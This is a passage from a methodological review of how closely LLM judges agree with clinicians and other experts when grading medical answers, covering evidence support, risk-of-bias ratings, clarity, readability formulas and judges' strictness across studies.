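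These results better fit the narrower claim that a source helps a judge more in checking whether something is present, such as a claim in a passage or a key point in an answer, than in deciding whether a difference in wording changes the advice. To test this properly, researchers would need to have the same judge grade the same answers with and without the source, then compare both sets of grades with experts' grades.

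The passages given to the judge also have to include the relevant text. VeriFact's agreement with clinicians improved as the judge received more facts from the record, and it was still improving at 50 facts, the most that the researchers' hardware allowed. A judge can reason correctly from the passages it has and still reject a true claim because the software failed to retrieve the right one.

### Support by a source and the quality of the source

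A bad source can fully support a claim. If an answer recommends a supplement and cites a small, badly run trial that found a benefit, a judge that checks whether citations support claims should pass it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the purpose. Adequacy depends on the study's design, its age, the people it covered and the authority of its publisher. The studies described so far mostly address the second question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues warn that a claim fully supported by a guideline may still be wrong if the guideline is out of date.

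The closest comparisons of expert and model grades on source quality concern *risk of bias*, the chance that flaws in a trial's design or reporting distorted its result. Reviewers at Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, grade this with the RoB 2 tool. Its questions cover five areas, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and how it handled missing data. The answers lead to an overall rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

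In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models apply the tool to 97 trials from one Cochrane review. GPT-5's overall ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.78 with the reviewers' agreed ratings. Its kappa was 0.70 for the questions on how the trials assigned patients but only 0.31 for those on how they measured outcomes. Trial reports often describe the assignment method explicitly, while judging whether a measurement was open to bias takes more interpretation.

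*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* compared four other models with a human standard and found far lower agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.13 with RoB 2, and from 0.27 to 0.39 with an earlier version of the tool. Differences in the trials, prompts or human ratings must account for much of the gap between the studies, because better models can't explain it. Even GPT-3.5, the oldest model that Liang and colleagues tested, reached 0.42 overall, while OpenAI's much stronger o3 had the lowest score in the other study. The results are too far apart for either study to be a safe basis for letting a model grade the quality of evidence without a local check.

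A model can also agree on the rating without having good grounds for it. Liang and colleagues took each model's answers and explanations, retrieved the five most relevant passages from the trial report, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the passages supported them. The passages supported GPT-5's own answers only 64.3% of the time on average, even though agreement on its overall ratings was high.

Support rose as the verifier received more passages, so some of the missing support may have been elsewhere in the report. The results also depended on the verifier, as GPT-3.5 found less support in most comparisons and more often labeled an item out of scope. But if even part of the shortfall is real, a model can give a trial the same rating as a Cochrane reviewer while citing reasons that the trial report doesn't contain.

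## Comparing grades on clarity

In the UK public health study, the two expert reviewers agreed less about clarity than about any other criterion, even though grading clarity, unlike grading evidence support, doesn't require checking the answer against a source. The LLM judge agreed well with one reviewer and poorly with the other.

| Clarity | Cohen's kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
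| Reviewer 1 and reviewer 2 | 0.35 | 0.17 to 0.51 |
| Judge and reviewer 1 | 0.26 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Judge and reviewer 2 | 0.61 | 0.45 to 0.76 |

### When a judge sides with one expert

The grades were pass or fail, so whenever the two reviewers disagreed about an answer, the judge's grade had to match one of theirs. A judge that favored neither reviewer would match each in about half of these cases. For example, if the reviewers disagreed on 24 of the 100 answers and the judge matched reviewer 2 on 18 of those, its raw agreement would be 12 percentage points higher with reviewer 2 than with reviewer 1, regardless of its grades on the other 76 answers. The intervals for the judge's two kappas don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

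Agreement with the judge does not show that reviewer 2 was right. The criterion combined several qualities, and the judge and reviewer 2 may have weighted them similarly.

Differences in strictness may also explain part of the split. If the judge and reviewer 2 failed the same number of answers, their macro-F1 would be 0.805, close to the reported 0.81. The same assumption gives 0.675 for the two reviewers, but the reported score is 0.66. That gap is small but too large to come from rounding, so reviewer 1 probably failed noticeably more or fewer answers than reviewer 2, though these statistics don't show which.

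The judge would look fairly good if compared with reviewer 2 alone, but poor if compared with reviewer 1 alone. Averaging the two comparisons doesn't help much. The judge's mean kappa with the two reviewers is about 0.44, higher than the reviewers' 0.35 with each other, so it would pass by the usual standard even though reviewer 1 would dispute many of its grades.

Feldman and colleagues still report clarity scores for the answering models, but they focus their later analysis on faithfulness and completeness. That was sensible, because the judge typically passed between 88% and 97% of the answers from medium and large models on clarity. The criterion is so unstable that a difference of a few points between two such models is very weak evidence that one is clearer. The smallest model, Google's Gemma-3-1B, scored much lower, and that gap is more likely to be real.

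### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

Kappa doesn't show why two graders disagree about clarity. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked the graders for their reasons. The researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answered each one. Ten registered dietitians compared the two answers to each diet question, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health.

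For each pair, the experts chose the better answer, first overall and then on two narrower questions, such as which answer was more accurate. They briefly explained every choice. GPT-4, the judge, did the same task twice, first with a plain prompt and then with an instruction to act as an expert dietitian or psychologist. All three models are now far behind current ones, so the reasons given for the choices are more useful than the percentages.

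| Agreement between judge and experts | Dietitians, plain prompt | Psychologists, plain prompt | Dietitians, expert prompt | Psychologists, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 60% | 68% | 64% |
| Clarity | 55% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 64% | 80% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 60% | 45% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 67% | 44% | 67% |

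On the overall choice, dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and psychologists 72%. Choosing at random between two answers would give 50% agreement. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.50 among dietitians and 0.44 among psychologists, while the judge's best results were 0.36 with dietitians and 0.28 with psychologists. This gap between the judge and the experts is considerably larger than it appears from the raw percentages.

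The figures for clarity are much less reliable because each group of narrower questions had only about ten questions per field. The fall from 70% to 40% among psychologists is therefore a difference of about three questions. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the expert prompt led GPT-4 to favour technical vocabulary, which may be right, but three questions are weak evidence for it. Even the four-point gain on the overall choice is only one question out of 25, so the study can't establish that telling a judge to act as an expert helps.

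The clarity group also included a question about which answer was more comprehensive, alongside one about which was explained more clearly. A longer answer can easily be more comprehensive but less clear. The researchers put a question about which answer an average person would find easier to follow under educational context instead. The 55% for dietitians therefore only partly measures clarity in the ordinary sense.

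The written explanations are more informative. Experts in both fields wanted short, logically ordered answers in plain words. One dietitian preferred an answer that was better organised and used "milk" instead of "dairy". A psychologist praised a brief answer about symptoms because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry.

GPT-4 tended to describe the more detailed answer as the clearer one. The experts judged detail by whether it would help the particular reader. For example, a dietitian praised one answer for explaining why it recommended each food, because this would help the client learn to choose. GPT-4's explanations, by contrast, often just repeated parts of the question or the answer.

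The software asked GPT-4 to explain its preference only after recording it, which weakens the explanations as evidence about the judge. They may be plausible accounts of GPT-4's choices rather than the reasons it made them. The experts also explained choices they had already made, but their comments contained clinical knowledge that wasn't in the answers.

Szymanski and colleagues then recruited ten lay people per field through an online platform. They chose which answer they thought was better overall, and GPT-4 with the plain prompt agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. With the expert prompt, agreement fell to 76%. The researchers attribute the agreement to companies training models largely on the preferences of lay people. It may also be that neither GPT-4 nor the lay people noticed clinical errors, so both chose based on fluency and detail.

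The difference between lay people and experts is less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.0001) suggests. The gap between 80% and 64% is equivalent to four questions out of 25, and the test seems to have treated each person's choices as independent, although everyone in a field compared the same 25 pairs. The gap went in the same direction in both fields, which is some evidence that the difference is real. But the lay people never answered the questions about clarity, so the result can't show whether GPT-4's clarity grades would be closer to theirs.

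### High agreement on clinical summaries

Studies of clinical summaries report much better agreement. Croxford and colleagues tested LLM judges on summaries that combined several notes from a patient's record. Judges and physicians both used the nine-item Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9). *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced this form because existing ones were often unsuitable for text written by LLMs. Three of its items relate to clarity (organisation, comprehensibility and brevity), and the others include accuracy, thoroughness and citation of sources.

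According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), the best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini. Its ICC with the physicians was 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854), and the median difference between its scores and theirs was zero. It took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes. Adding worked examples to the prompt made some judges worse, including GPT-4o. Panels of several LLMs did no better than the best single judge.

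An ICC of 0.818 is high, but it covers the whole form, so it doesn't show how well the judge graded clarity. Errors on separate items can cancel out in the total. For example, a judge that scores a summary one point too high for brevity and one point too low for thoroughness gives it the same total as the physicians do.

The judge in Pakull and colleagues' audit made errors of this kind, overrating the brevity of report summaries and underrating their thoroughness. The inflated scores for brevity fit Szymanski and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 didn't treat length as a fault. A hospital that wanted shorter summaries would get little help from such a judge, even if its total scores were good.

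*AI Consilium* (2026), which presents a benchmark of LLM second opinions on medical cases, argues that researchers should compare an LLM judge with physicians separately on each criterion, since agreement on one may not carry over to another. The evidence on clarity supports that advice.

Another reason agreement is higher for clinical summaries may be that the physicians who graded them were the kind of people who would read them. A physician can judge from experience whether a summary for physicians is well organised. A psychologist grading an answer for an anxious patient has to imagine how the patient would read it, and two psychologists may imagine different patients.

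### Grammar and empathy

Grammar ought to be the easiest part of clarity for a language model to grade. *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) included it as one of eight separate criteria. Four LLMs each answered 270 questions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website, producing 1,080 answers. Three doctors graded each answer, and the middle grade counted as correct. Five open-weight models then graded the same answers without reference answers.

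The table compares the judges' average accuracy with what a judge would achieve by giving every answer the doctors' most common grade.

| Quality | Five judges, average accuracy | Same grade for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Scientific consensus | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Absence of bias | 96.6% | 100% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95.4% | 79.0% |
| Likelihood of harm | 78.6% | 100% |
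| Extent of harm | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| Missing content | 68.2% | 85.9% |
| Empathy | 48.6% | 96.4% |

Every judge scored 99% on grammar, but the doctors found errors in only about two of the 1,080 answers. A judge that passed every answer would have scored slightly higher. Genovese and colleagues list grammar among the qualities on which LLM judges align most closely with clinicians. That may well be true of modern models, but this result can't support the claim because the sample contained almost no bad grammar.

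The judges beat the fixed grade on only two qualities, scientific consensus and inappropriate content. The averages also need some caution because two of the five judges, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, have identical accuracy on all eight qualities. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, and one set of figures may be a copying error.

The judges graded empathy least accurately, with accuracy ranging from 30% to 61%. The doctors' final empathy grade was the same for 96.4% of the answers, so a judge that was wrong half the time must have given many of those answers a different grade. This looks more like a different standard for how much warmth counts as empathy than like random error.

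Disagreement among the doctors doesn't fully explain the result either. They agreed more on empathy than on any of the other seven qualities, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44. But alpha for individual pairs ranged from almost 0 to 0.61, so quite different views may lie behind the middle grade, as they did for the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues.

A sample with more bad answers would be a better test. Diekmann and colleagues built one for grading scientific consensus, using ChatGPT to write 35 false but plausible answers. The judges caught all but one, which wrongly named unpasteurised milk as a source of Kyasanur Forest disease, a viral infection. Milk does spread several similar diseases, so the claim is easy to believe.

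Researchers could test clarity in the same way. They could take a clear answer and make one change at a time, such as moving the recommendation to the end, adding an unexplained technical term or inserting a grammatical error. A competent judge should lower its score each time. This would show which faults the judge overlooks, without requiring experts to agree about borderline answers. People would still have to decide how much each fault should count.

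### Whose judgement of clarity should count

Most of these studies treat the expert's grade as the correct one. This makes sense for evidence support, where experts know things that patients don't, but less sense for clarity if the answer is meant for a patient.

Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, used GPT-4o mini to write plain-language summaries of two consecutive daily notes for each of 50 patients in a children's heart intensive care unit. Two paediatric cardiologists and two parents of heart patients then read each summary next to the original notes and rated it. None of the parents had a medical background.

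| Rating, from 1 to 4 | Parents | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 3.36 | Not rated |
| Helpful | 3.25 to 3.36 on three questions | 2.97 on one question |
| Clinically accurate | Not rated | 3.19 |
| Includes all key information | Not rated | 3.04 |

The parents found the summaries more helpful than the physicians expected families to find them, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007). Parents found some summaries very helpful even though physicians thought they were of little help. Han and colleagues conclude that evaluating such summaries without parents may underestimate their value.

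The physicians may instead have marked the summaries down for omissions that the parents couldn't recognise, in which case the parents overestimated the summaries' value. The study can't show which interpretation is right, and because only the parents rated readability, it doesn't directly compare the two groups on clarity. The parents also read about other people's children, which is a calmer task than reading about one's own. Some came from a parents' advocacy group and probably knew more about heart disease than a family new to the ward.

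Readers are the best judges of whether a text is easy to follow, but they can't reliably tell whether they have understood it. Someone with a stomach bug may find the advice to stay at home for 48 hours clear and still count from the wrong moment. An expert knows which misunderstandings are likely and which are dangerous. The psychologist who worried about readers with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, used knowledge that few readers have.

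Dividing the work between patients and experts would make sense. Patients could rate how easy an answer is to read and say what they would do next, and an expert could check whether that matches the intended advice. This would measure patients' understanding directly instead of asking either group to guess at it. It would cost more than a rating form, but researchers would need it for only a sample of answers.

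The choice of human graders also changes what counts as a good LLM judge. If a criterion asks whether a lay reader can follow an answer, agreement with lay readers matters more, and disagreement with a dietitian isn't necessarily a failure. None of these studies had patients and an LLM judge grade the same answers for clarity. Until a study does, a judge's clarity score is best understood as an estimate of what a clinician would think of the writing or, in the public health study, what one particular reviewer would think.

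### What readability formulas measure

A readability formula avoids the problem of choosing a grader, because it requires no judgement at all. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, one of the most common, estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

A readability formula gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing, which makes it useful for checking whether a model followed a reading-level instruction. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for summaries at a sixth-to-eighth-grade level, but the summaries scored at a grade level of 10.6, which means their sentences, their words or both were too long.

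The parents still found the summaries easy to read. Parents of heart patients may already know long words such as "echocardiogram", which the formula counts as difficult. Han and colleagues warn that families with lower health literacy might find the summaries harder. The formula and the parents' ratings measure different things, so a study that reported only one of them would be misleading.

The formula is also blind to most of what the experts meant by clarity. The invented answer about a sore knee, from the discussion of criteria, has 44 words, four sentences and about 69 syllables. Its grade is

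0.39 × 11 + 11.8 × 1.57 − 15.59 ≈ 7.2,

which is comfortably within the range that Han and colleagues requested. Yet this is the answer that failed on organisation, focus and ease for a lay reader. Putting the sentences in a better order would not change the grade, because the formula ignores order.

The formula can even rate a clearer answer as harder to read. "NSAID" has two syllables when spoken as a word, so the formula treats it as no harder than "runners". Replacing it with "anti-inflammatory painkiller" would help most patients, but it would raise the grade from 7.2 to about 9.0, outside the target range.

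## Whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than the experts

An LLM judge can rank answers in the same order as the experts but score them much lower. It can also match the experts' average score and still rank the answers badly. For example, if experts score five answers 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both averages are 3 but the rankings are reversed. A study that reports only averages or only rankings can therefore miss a serious fault.

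Strictness matters most when a single score triggers a decision, such as withholding any answer that scores below 3. It matters less for choosing between two models, provided the judge is equally strict with both.

### Equal discrimination, different pass marks

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) presents an app that answers medical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. To choose a judge for the app, Ren gave five models 6,853 answer-criterion pairs from HealthBench that physicians had already graded. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. GPT-5's rate was nearly 19 percentage points lower, and gpt-oss-120b's was 3.8 points lower. The largest open-weight models marked more criteria as met than the physicians did.

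The table covers the pairs on which physicians agreed with one another. The AUC measures discrimination and, for yes/no grades, is the average of the two columns before it.

| Judge | Agreement with physicians | Met criteria it marked as met | Unmet criteria it marked as not met | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.70 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.74 |
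| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.76 |
| A grader that marks everything as met | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

Four of the five judges are about equally good at telling met criteria from unmet ones. GPT-5 is no worse at this than gpt-oss-120b, but it requires more before it marks a criterion as met. As a result, its agreement with physicians is 13 points lower than that of a grader that marks every criterion as met. Someone choosing a judge by agreement alone would pick Llama-4 Maverick, which missed more than half of the failures.

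Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because its rate was closest to the physicians' and partly because anyone can rerun an open model. That choice makes sense for estimating the average quality of the app's answers. GPT-5 could be a good choice for catching bad answers, despite its low agreement. It caught 82% of the unmet criteria, compared with 68% for gpt-oss-120b, but it also rejected 30% of the criteria that physicians considered met, compared with 16%.

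A stricter judge can still rank the same model first. For ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with a judge they had aligned with physicians' grades. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for each of the 11 answering models, but both judges ranked GPT-5.2 first.

Adding a fixed number of points to a judge's scores only works if the judge is about equally strict with good and bad answers, which isn't guaranteed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of school essays rather than health answers, found that on some tests a judge's strictness changed with the quality of the essay. Across 11 LLM judges, the gap between the strictest and the most lenient was 15% to 33% of the score range, while pairs of trained human raters differed by 1% or less. The largest gap among 11 judges is expected to exceed the gap within one pair, but even after allowing for that,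 the LLM judges' strictness varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

A judge can give answers lower scores than other judges do and still rank them higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), eight models scored and then ranked their own and one another's answers to clinical questions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them about two places higher out of eight. Physicians had not yet graded the answers, so the study can't show which judges were closer to expert opinion.

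### Six clinicians and five judges in Rwanda

The Rwandan study by Williams and colleagues examines strictness in the most detail. Its six clinicians were general practitioners with three to five years' experience, recruited from a district hospital. The five judges were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-OSS and MedGemma, a medical model from Google.

The form had eleven criteria, each rated on a five-point scale. Four covered medical quality: agreement with medical consensus, understanding of the question, knowledge and reasoning. Two covered irrelevant and missing content, and two covered the extent and likelihood of harm. The other three were clear communication, understanding of the local context and freedom from demographic bias.

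The clinicians had discussed any scores more than a point apart, so the study compares the judges with scores reached partly through discussion. The researchers did not record how these discussions changed the scores, and a judge that looks strict compared with the final scores might have looked less strict compared with the original ones.

A simple average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be how graders use the scale. Williams and colleagues instead used an ordinal model, which treats each score as a series of hurdles: at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5. For each hurdle *k*, the model has the form

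log(odds of scoring at least *k*) = term for hurdle *k* + term for the grader + other terms.

The difference between a judge's term and the clinicians' term gives an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means the judge is as strict as the clinicians, below 1 means it is stricter, and above 1 means it is more lenient. The model assumes the ratio is the same at every hurdle.

The researchers set limits for equivalence in advance. A judge counted as equivalent overall if there was at least a 95% probability that its odds ratio lay between 0.80 and 1.25. For a single criterion, the same probability was required that its expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians'.

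| Judge | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Criteria matched, of 11 | Remaining criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.33 (0.31 to 0.34) | 2 | Stricter on 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.08) | 4 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | More lenient overall | 3 | Mixed |
| GPT-OSS | More lenient overall | 0 | Mixed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.81 (5.37 to 6.29) | 1 | More lenient on 8 |

The paper reports two matched criteria for GPT-5 in the results but only one in the discussion. GPT-5 is clearly strict with either number.

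No judge passed the test for equivalence with the clinicians overall. Claude came closest, with a ratio of 0.88, and failed more because its estimate was uncertain than because it was shown to differ from the clinicians. Its interval is over four times as wide as GPT-5's on the statistical model's logarithmic scale. With an interval as narrow as GPT-5's, the same ratio would have passed easily.

Claude's overall ratio also makes it look closer to the clinicians than it was. On the seven criteria where it didn't match them, it was sometimes a little too strict and sometimes a little too lenient, so its errors partly cancelled out.

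### What the odds ratios mean in practice

Gemini's odds ratio of 5.81 means that its odds of giving a high score were 5.81 times the clinicians' odds, not that it gave high scores 5.81 times as often. If clinicians give an answer a high score, such as 4 or 5, 60% of the time, their odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. With GPT-5's odds ratio of 0.33, the odds are 1.5 × 0.33 = 0.495, and the probability is 0.495/1.495, or about 33%. With Gemini's, the odds are 1.5 × 5.81 = 8.7, and the probability is about 90%.

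The same ratios have quite different effects on weak and strong answers:

| Clinicians give a high score | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 8% | 18% | 59% |
| 60% of the time | 33% | 57% | 90% |
| 90% of the time | 75% | 89% | 98% |

A lenient judge is most misleading when the answers are poor. Gemini's 98% is hard to distinguish from the clinicians' 90% on good answers, but Gemini would give high ratings more than half the time on answers that clinicians rate highly only a fifth of the time. A team that tested Gemini only on good answers could easily conclude that it matched their experts well.

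The equivalence limits are fairly narrow by comparison. If clinicians gave a high score 60% of the time, a judge at the limits would give one about 55% or 65% of the time. All these probabilities are illustrations, because the odds ratios average over eleven criteria, and a judge's strictness varied across them.

### Failures that a stricter judge would not fix

The LLM judges in the Rwandan study also ranked answers differently from the clinicians. Kendall's tau, which is unaffected by a constant difference in strictness, averaged 0.24 between a judge and a clinician, 0.37 between two clinicians and 0.51 between two judges. Making GPT-5 more lenient and Gemini stricter would bring their average scores closer to the clinicians' but leave much of this disagreement in ranking.

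Demographic bias is the clearest example. The criterion measured how far an answer avoided bias based on characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity or income. Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw differences between answers. No judge met the standard for equivalence.

Williams and colleagues conclude that the models can't recognise biased content, but the clinicians disagreed among themselves about this criterion, so it isn't certain which answers were biased. Whichever they were, the judges' uniform scores don't distinguish them from the rest, and lowering every score by a point wouldn't change that. The judges did not show the same failure on understanding of the local context, a criterion that seems closely related.

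Every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient about irrelevant content, but the judges weren't similarly lenient about missing information. A single correction for strictness would therefore make grades more accurate on some criteria and less accurate on others.

Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, whose developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested. They suggest that the rubrics may explain the difference, since HealthBench uses narrow yes/no criteria and the Rwandan form uses general criteria scored on a five-point scale. This may be partly right, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5 was also much stricter than physicians when Ren tested it on HealthBench's own criteria.

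### One rubric, two judges, 89% and 57%

Two LLM judges can also differ greatly in strictness. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) gave four models 40 invented cases about devices for treating blood vessels, such as stents. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, then graded all the answers with the same rubric. It had six criteria, each scored from 0 to 2, so a model could earn at most 480 points across the 40 cases.

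| Answering model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 63% |

Across all four models, GPT-4o gave about 74% of the available points and Claude gave about 83%. However, GPT-4o gave higher scores than Claude did to the answers from Llama and from Claude itself.

The 158-point gap on Gemini has a more specific cause. Gemini answered the wrong case 15 times, for example by recommending a device for a different patient. Claude gave these answers credit if the reasoning was medically sound, while GPT-4o gave them almost none on several criteria. An answer can lose at most two points per criterion, so these 15 answers can account for up to about 136 of the 158 points.

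None of the six criteria covered an answer to the wrong case. One sentence in the rubric could have specified how to score such an answer, and most clinicians would presumably want to give it no credit.

That is only a presumption, because the study had no human raters. Dinc and Ardic left them out deliberately to study disagreement between judges rather than accuracy, so the results can't show whether either judge was stricter or more lenient than experts.

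The paper also contradicts itself. Its text says that both judges put Gemini in a lower tier, at 63% or below, but its table shows Claude giving Gemini 89%. It reports an ICC of only 0.153 between the judges, but for two of the four answering models, the researchers had not kept GPT-4o's scores for individual cases and reconstructed them from totals. The totals are therefore more trustworthy than the ICC, and they are enough to show that the choice of judge can decide whether a model appears excellent or mediocre.

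### Results from newer judges

Several studies of newer models find them strict. In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro graded 40 transcripts of junior doctors interviewing simulated patients in Japanese. On a scale from 1 to 6, scores averaged 5.18 from two clinical educators, 4.09 from Gemini and 3.68 from GPT-5.2.

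On this scale, a 5 generally means that the doctor can work without direct supervision and a 4 means that they need it, so the difference between the educators' scores and GPT-5.2's would matter to a trainee. The difference was largest for managing the patient's care, where the educators gave 5.20 and GPT-5.2 gave 2.93. In earlier work by the same group, GPT-4 was too generous on physical examination, clinical reasoning and patient notes.

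The study concerns doctors in training rather than AI answers, and educators may be more lenient with trainees than with a chatbot. The ICCs between the models and the educators were very low, at 0.04 and 0.22. This doesn't prove that the models ranked the trainees badly, because a large gap in strictness can lower an ICC by itself.

Other new models have been more lenient than clinicians. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut the second half of the user's last message from HealthBench conversations and collected four models' replies. A good reply would acknowledge that information was missing, ask for it or avoid a confident conclusion. Four LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, then graded 50 of the replies.

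The four LLM judges approved between 66% and 84% of the replies. One independent clinician approved 52% and the other 70%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the other clinician's approval rate was within the judges' range. A study with only one of these clinicians could have found the judges more lenient than the expert, or neither consistently stricter nor more lenient, depending on which clinician it used.

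The 50 replies came from 33 shortened conversations, but 14 of these conversations could still be answered without the missing text, so many of the cuts did not work as intended. On the 28 replies where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information really was missing, the judges approved 79% on average. The two clinicians approved 46% and 68%, so the average judge was more lenient than both. This is better evidence of leniency, although the sample is small and its selection depended on the author's view of the cuts.

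Some studies found smaller differences, or none overall. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, the judge's average scores were 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than rheumatologists' on a three-point scale, but the comparison covered only ten cases. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the judge graded answers to patients' questions about surgery. It agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time and was neither stricter nor more lenient overall. It sorted answers into four fixed categories, which leaves less room for differences in strictness than a scale does.

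LLM judges are therefore not consistently stricter or more lenient than experts. The most consistent pattern is that OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 were strict in four settings. However, GPT-5.5 was more lenient than the stricter clinician in Afrasyab's study. Gemini 2.5 Pro was very lenient in Rwanda, and Gemini 3.0 Pro was strict in Japan. The published evidence is also limited. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 health studies and found that 36 did not test their judges for any bias.

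### How strictness changes with the rubric

The same model can be stricter than experts on one dataset and more lenient on another. On HealthBench, gpt-oss-120b was only slightly stricter than physicians. In *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on cancer of the upper throat, it agreed with physicians on 51.8% of the criteria they marked as met and 85.8% of those they marked as unmet. These rates imply that the model marked about 31% of criteria as met, while physicians marked about 45%. On the German clinical summaries that Pakull and colleagues used, the model was too lenient on most criteria.

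In the German results, whether the model was stricter or more lenient also depended on the type of document. Its usefulness scores were 0.54 points too high on summaries of medical reports and 0.21 points too low on summaries of nursing records. Similarly, *MeditronFO* (2026) found Google's Gemma-4-31B more lenient than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's case-specific criteria but stricter on its 34 general ones.

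The rubric can affect strictness far more than an instruction to be strict. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026), four open-weight models graded treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. Each model scored the same recommendations from 0 to 100, once with a rubric written for the patient and once without one. The researchers also used prompts that asked for lenient, moderate or strict grading.

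Asking the judges to grade strictly rather than leniently lowered scores by about two points. Adding the rubric lowered them by 8 to 50 points, depending on which of seven clinical questions the judges were grading. Without a rubric, the average score for every question was between 74 and 78, which suggests that the judges gave a fairly good score almost by default.

The rubric also helped the judges distinguish recommendations by models that had received reference documents from those by models that had not. The score gap between the two groups was 1.8 to 5.1 times as wide with the rubric. Part of that increase may come from overlap between the documents and the rubric, and the methods with and without the rubric also produced scores differently. The study had no human scores for comparison, so it can't show whether the rubric made the judges too strict or corrected judges that had been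 too lenient.

A judge can also appear too strict because its rubric is wrong for the setting. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare, changing details such as emergency numbers, available medicines and guidelines, and compared the result with a plain machine translation. Among the criteria they had modified, 17.7% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded again. On the adapted criteria that penalise bad advice, wrongful penalties fell by 7.1 percentage points. The judge had been using the translated rubric to mark down advice that was correct in Japan, and making the judge more lenient would have hidden that error without fixing the rubric.

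## Why judges and experts reach different verdicts

Correcting an LLM judge's strictness works only if the judge and the experts grade answers by the same criteria. Comparisons of their written reasons suggest that their criteria often differ, even when they give the same grade.

### The same verdict for different reasons

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, by DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, tests whether LLM judges can tell when an answer to a patient leaves out something important. One of its two datasets, MedExpert, contains 540 answers to clinician-written questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had listed each answer's omissions and rated their potential harm. The study counted an answer as incomplete if any omission was rated worse than mild, which applied to 34% of the answers.

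The other dataset contained 1,281 HealthBench questions from a patient's point of view, each with the benchmark's "ideal" answer. GPT-4.1 checked these answers against clinicians' criteria for completeness. An answer that met fewer than 75% of the criteria counted as incomplete.

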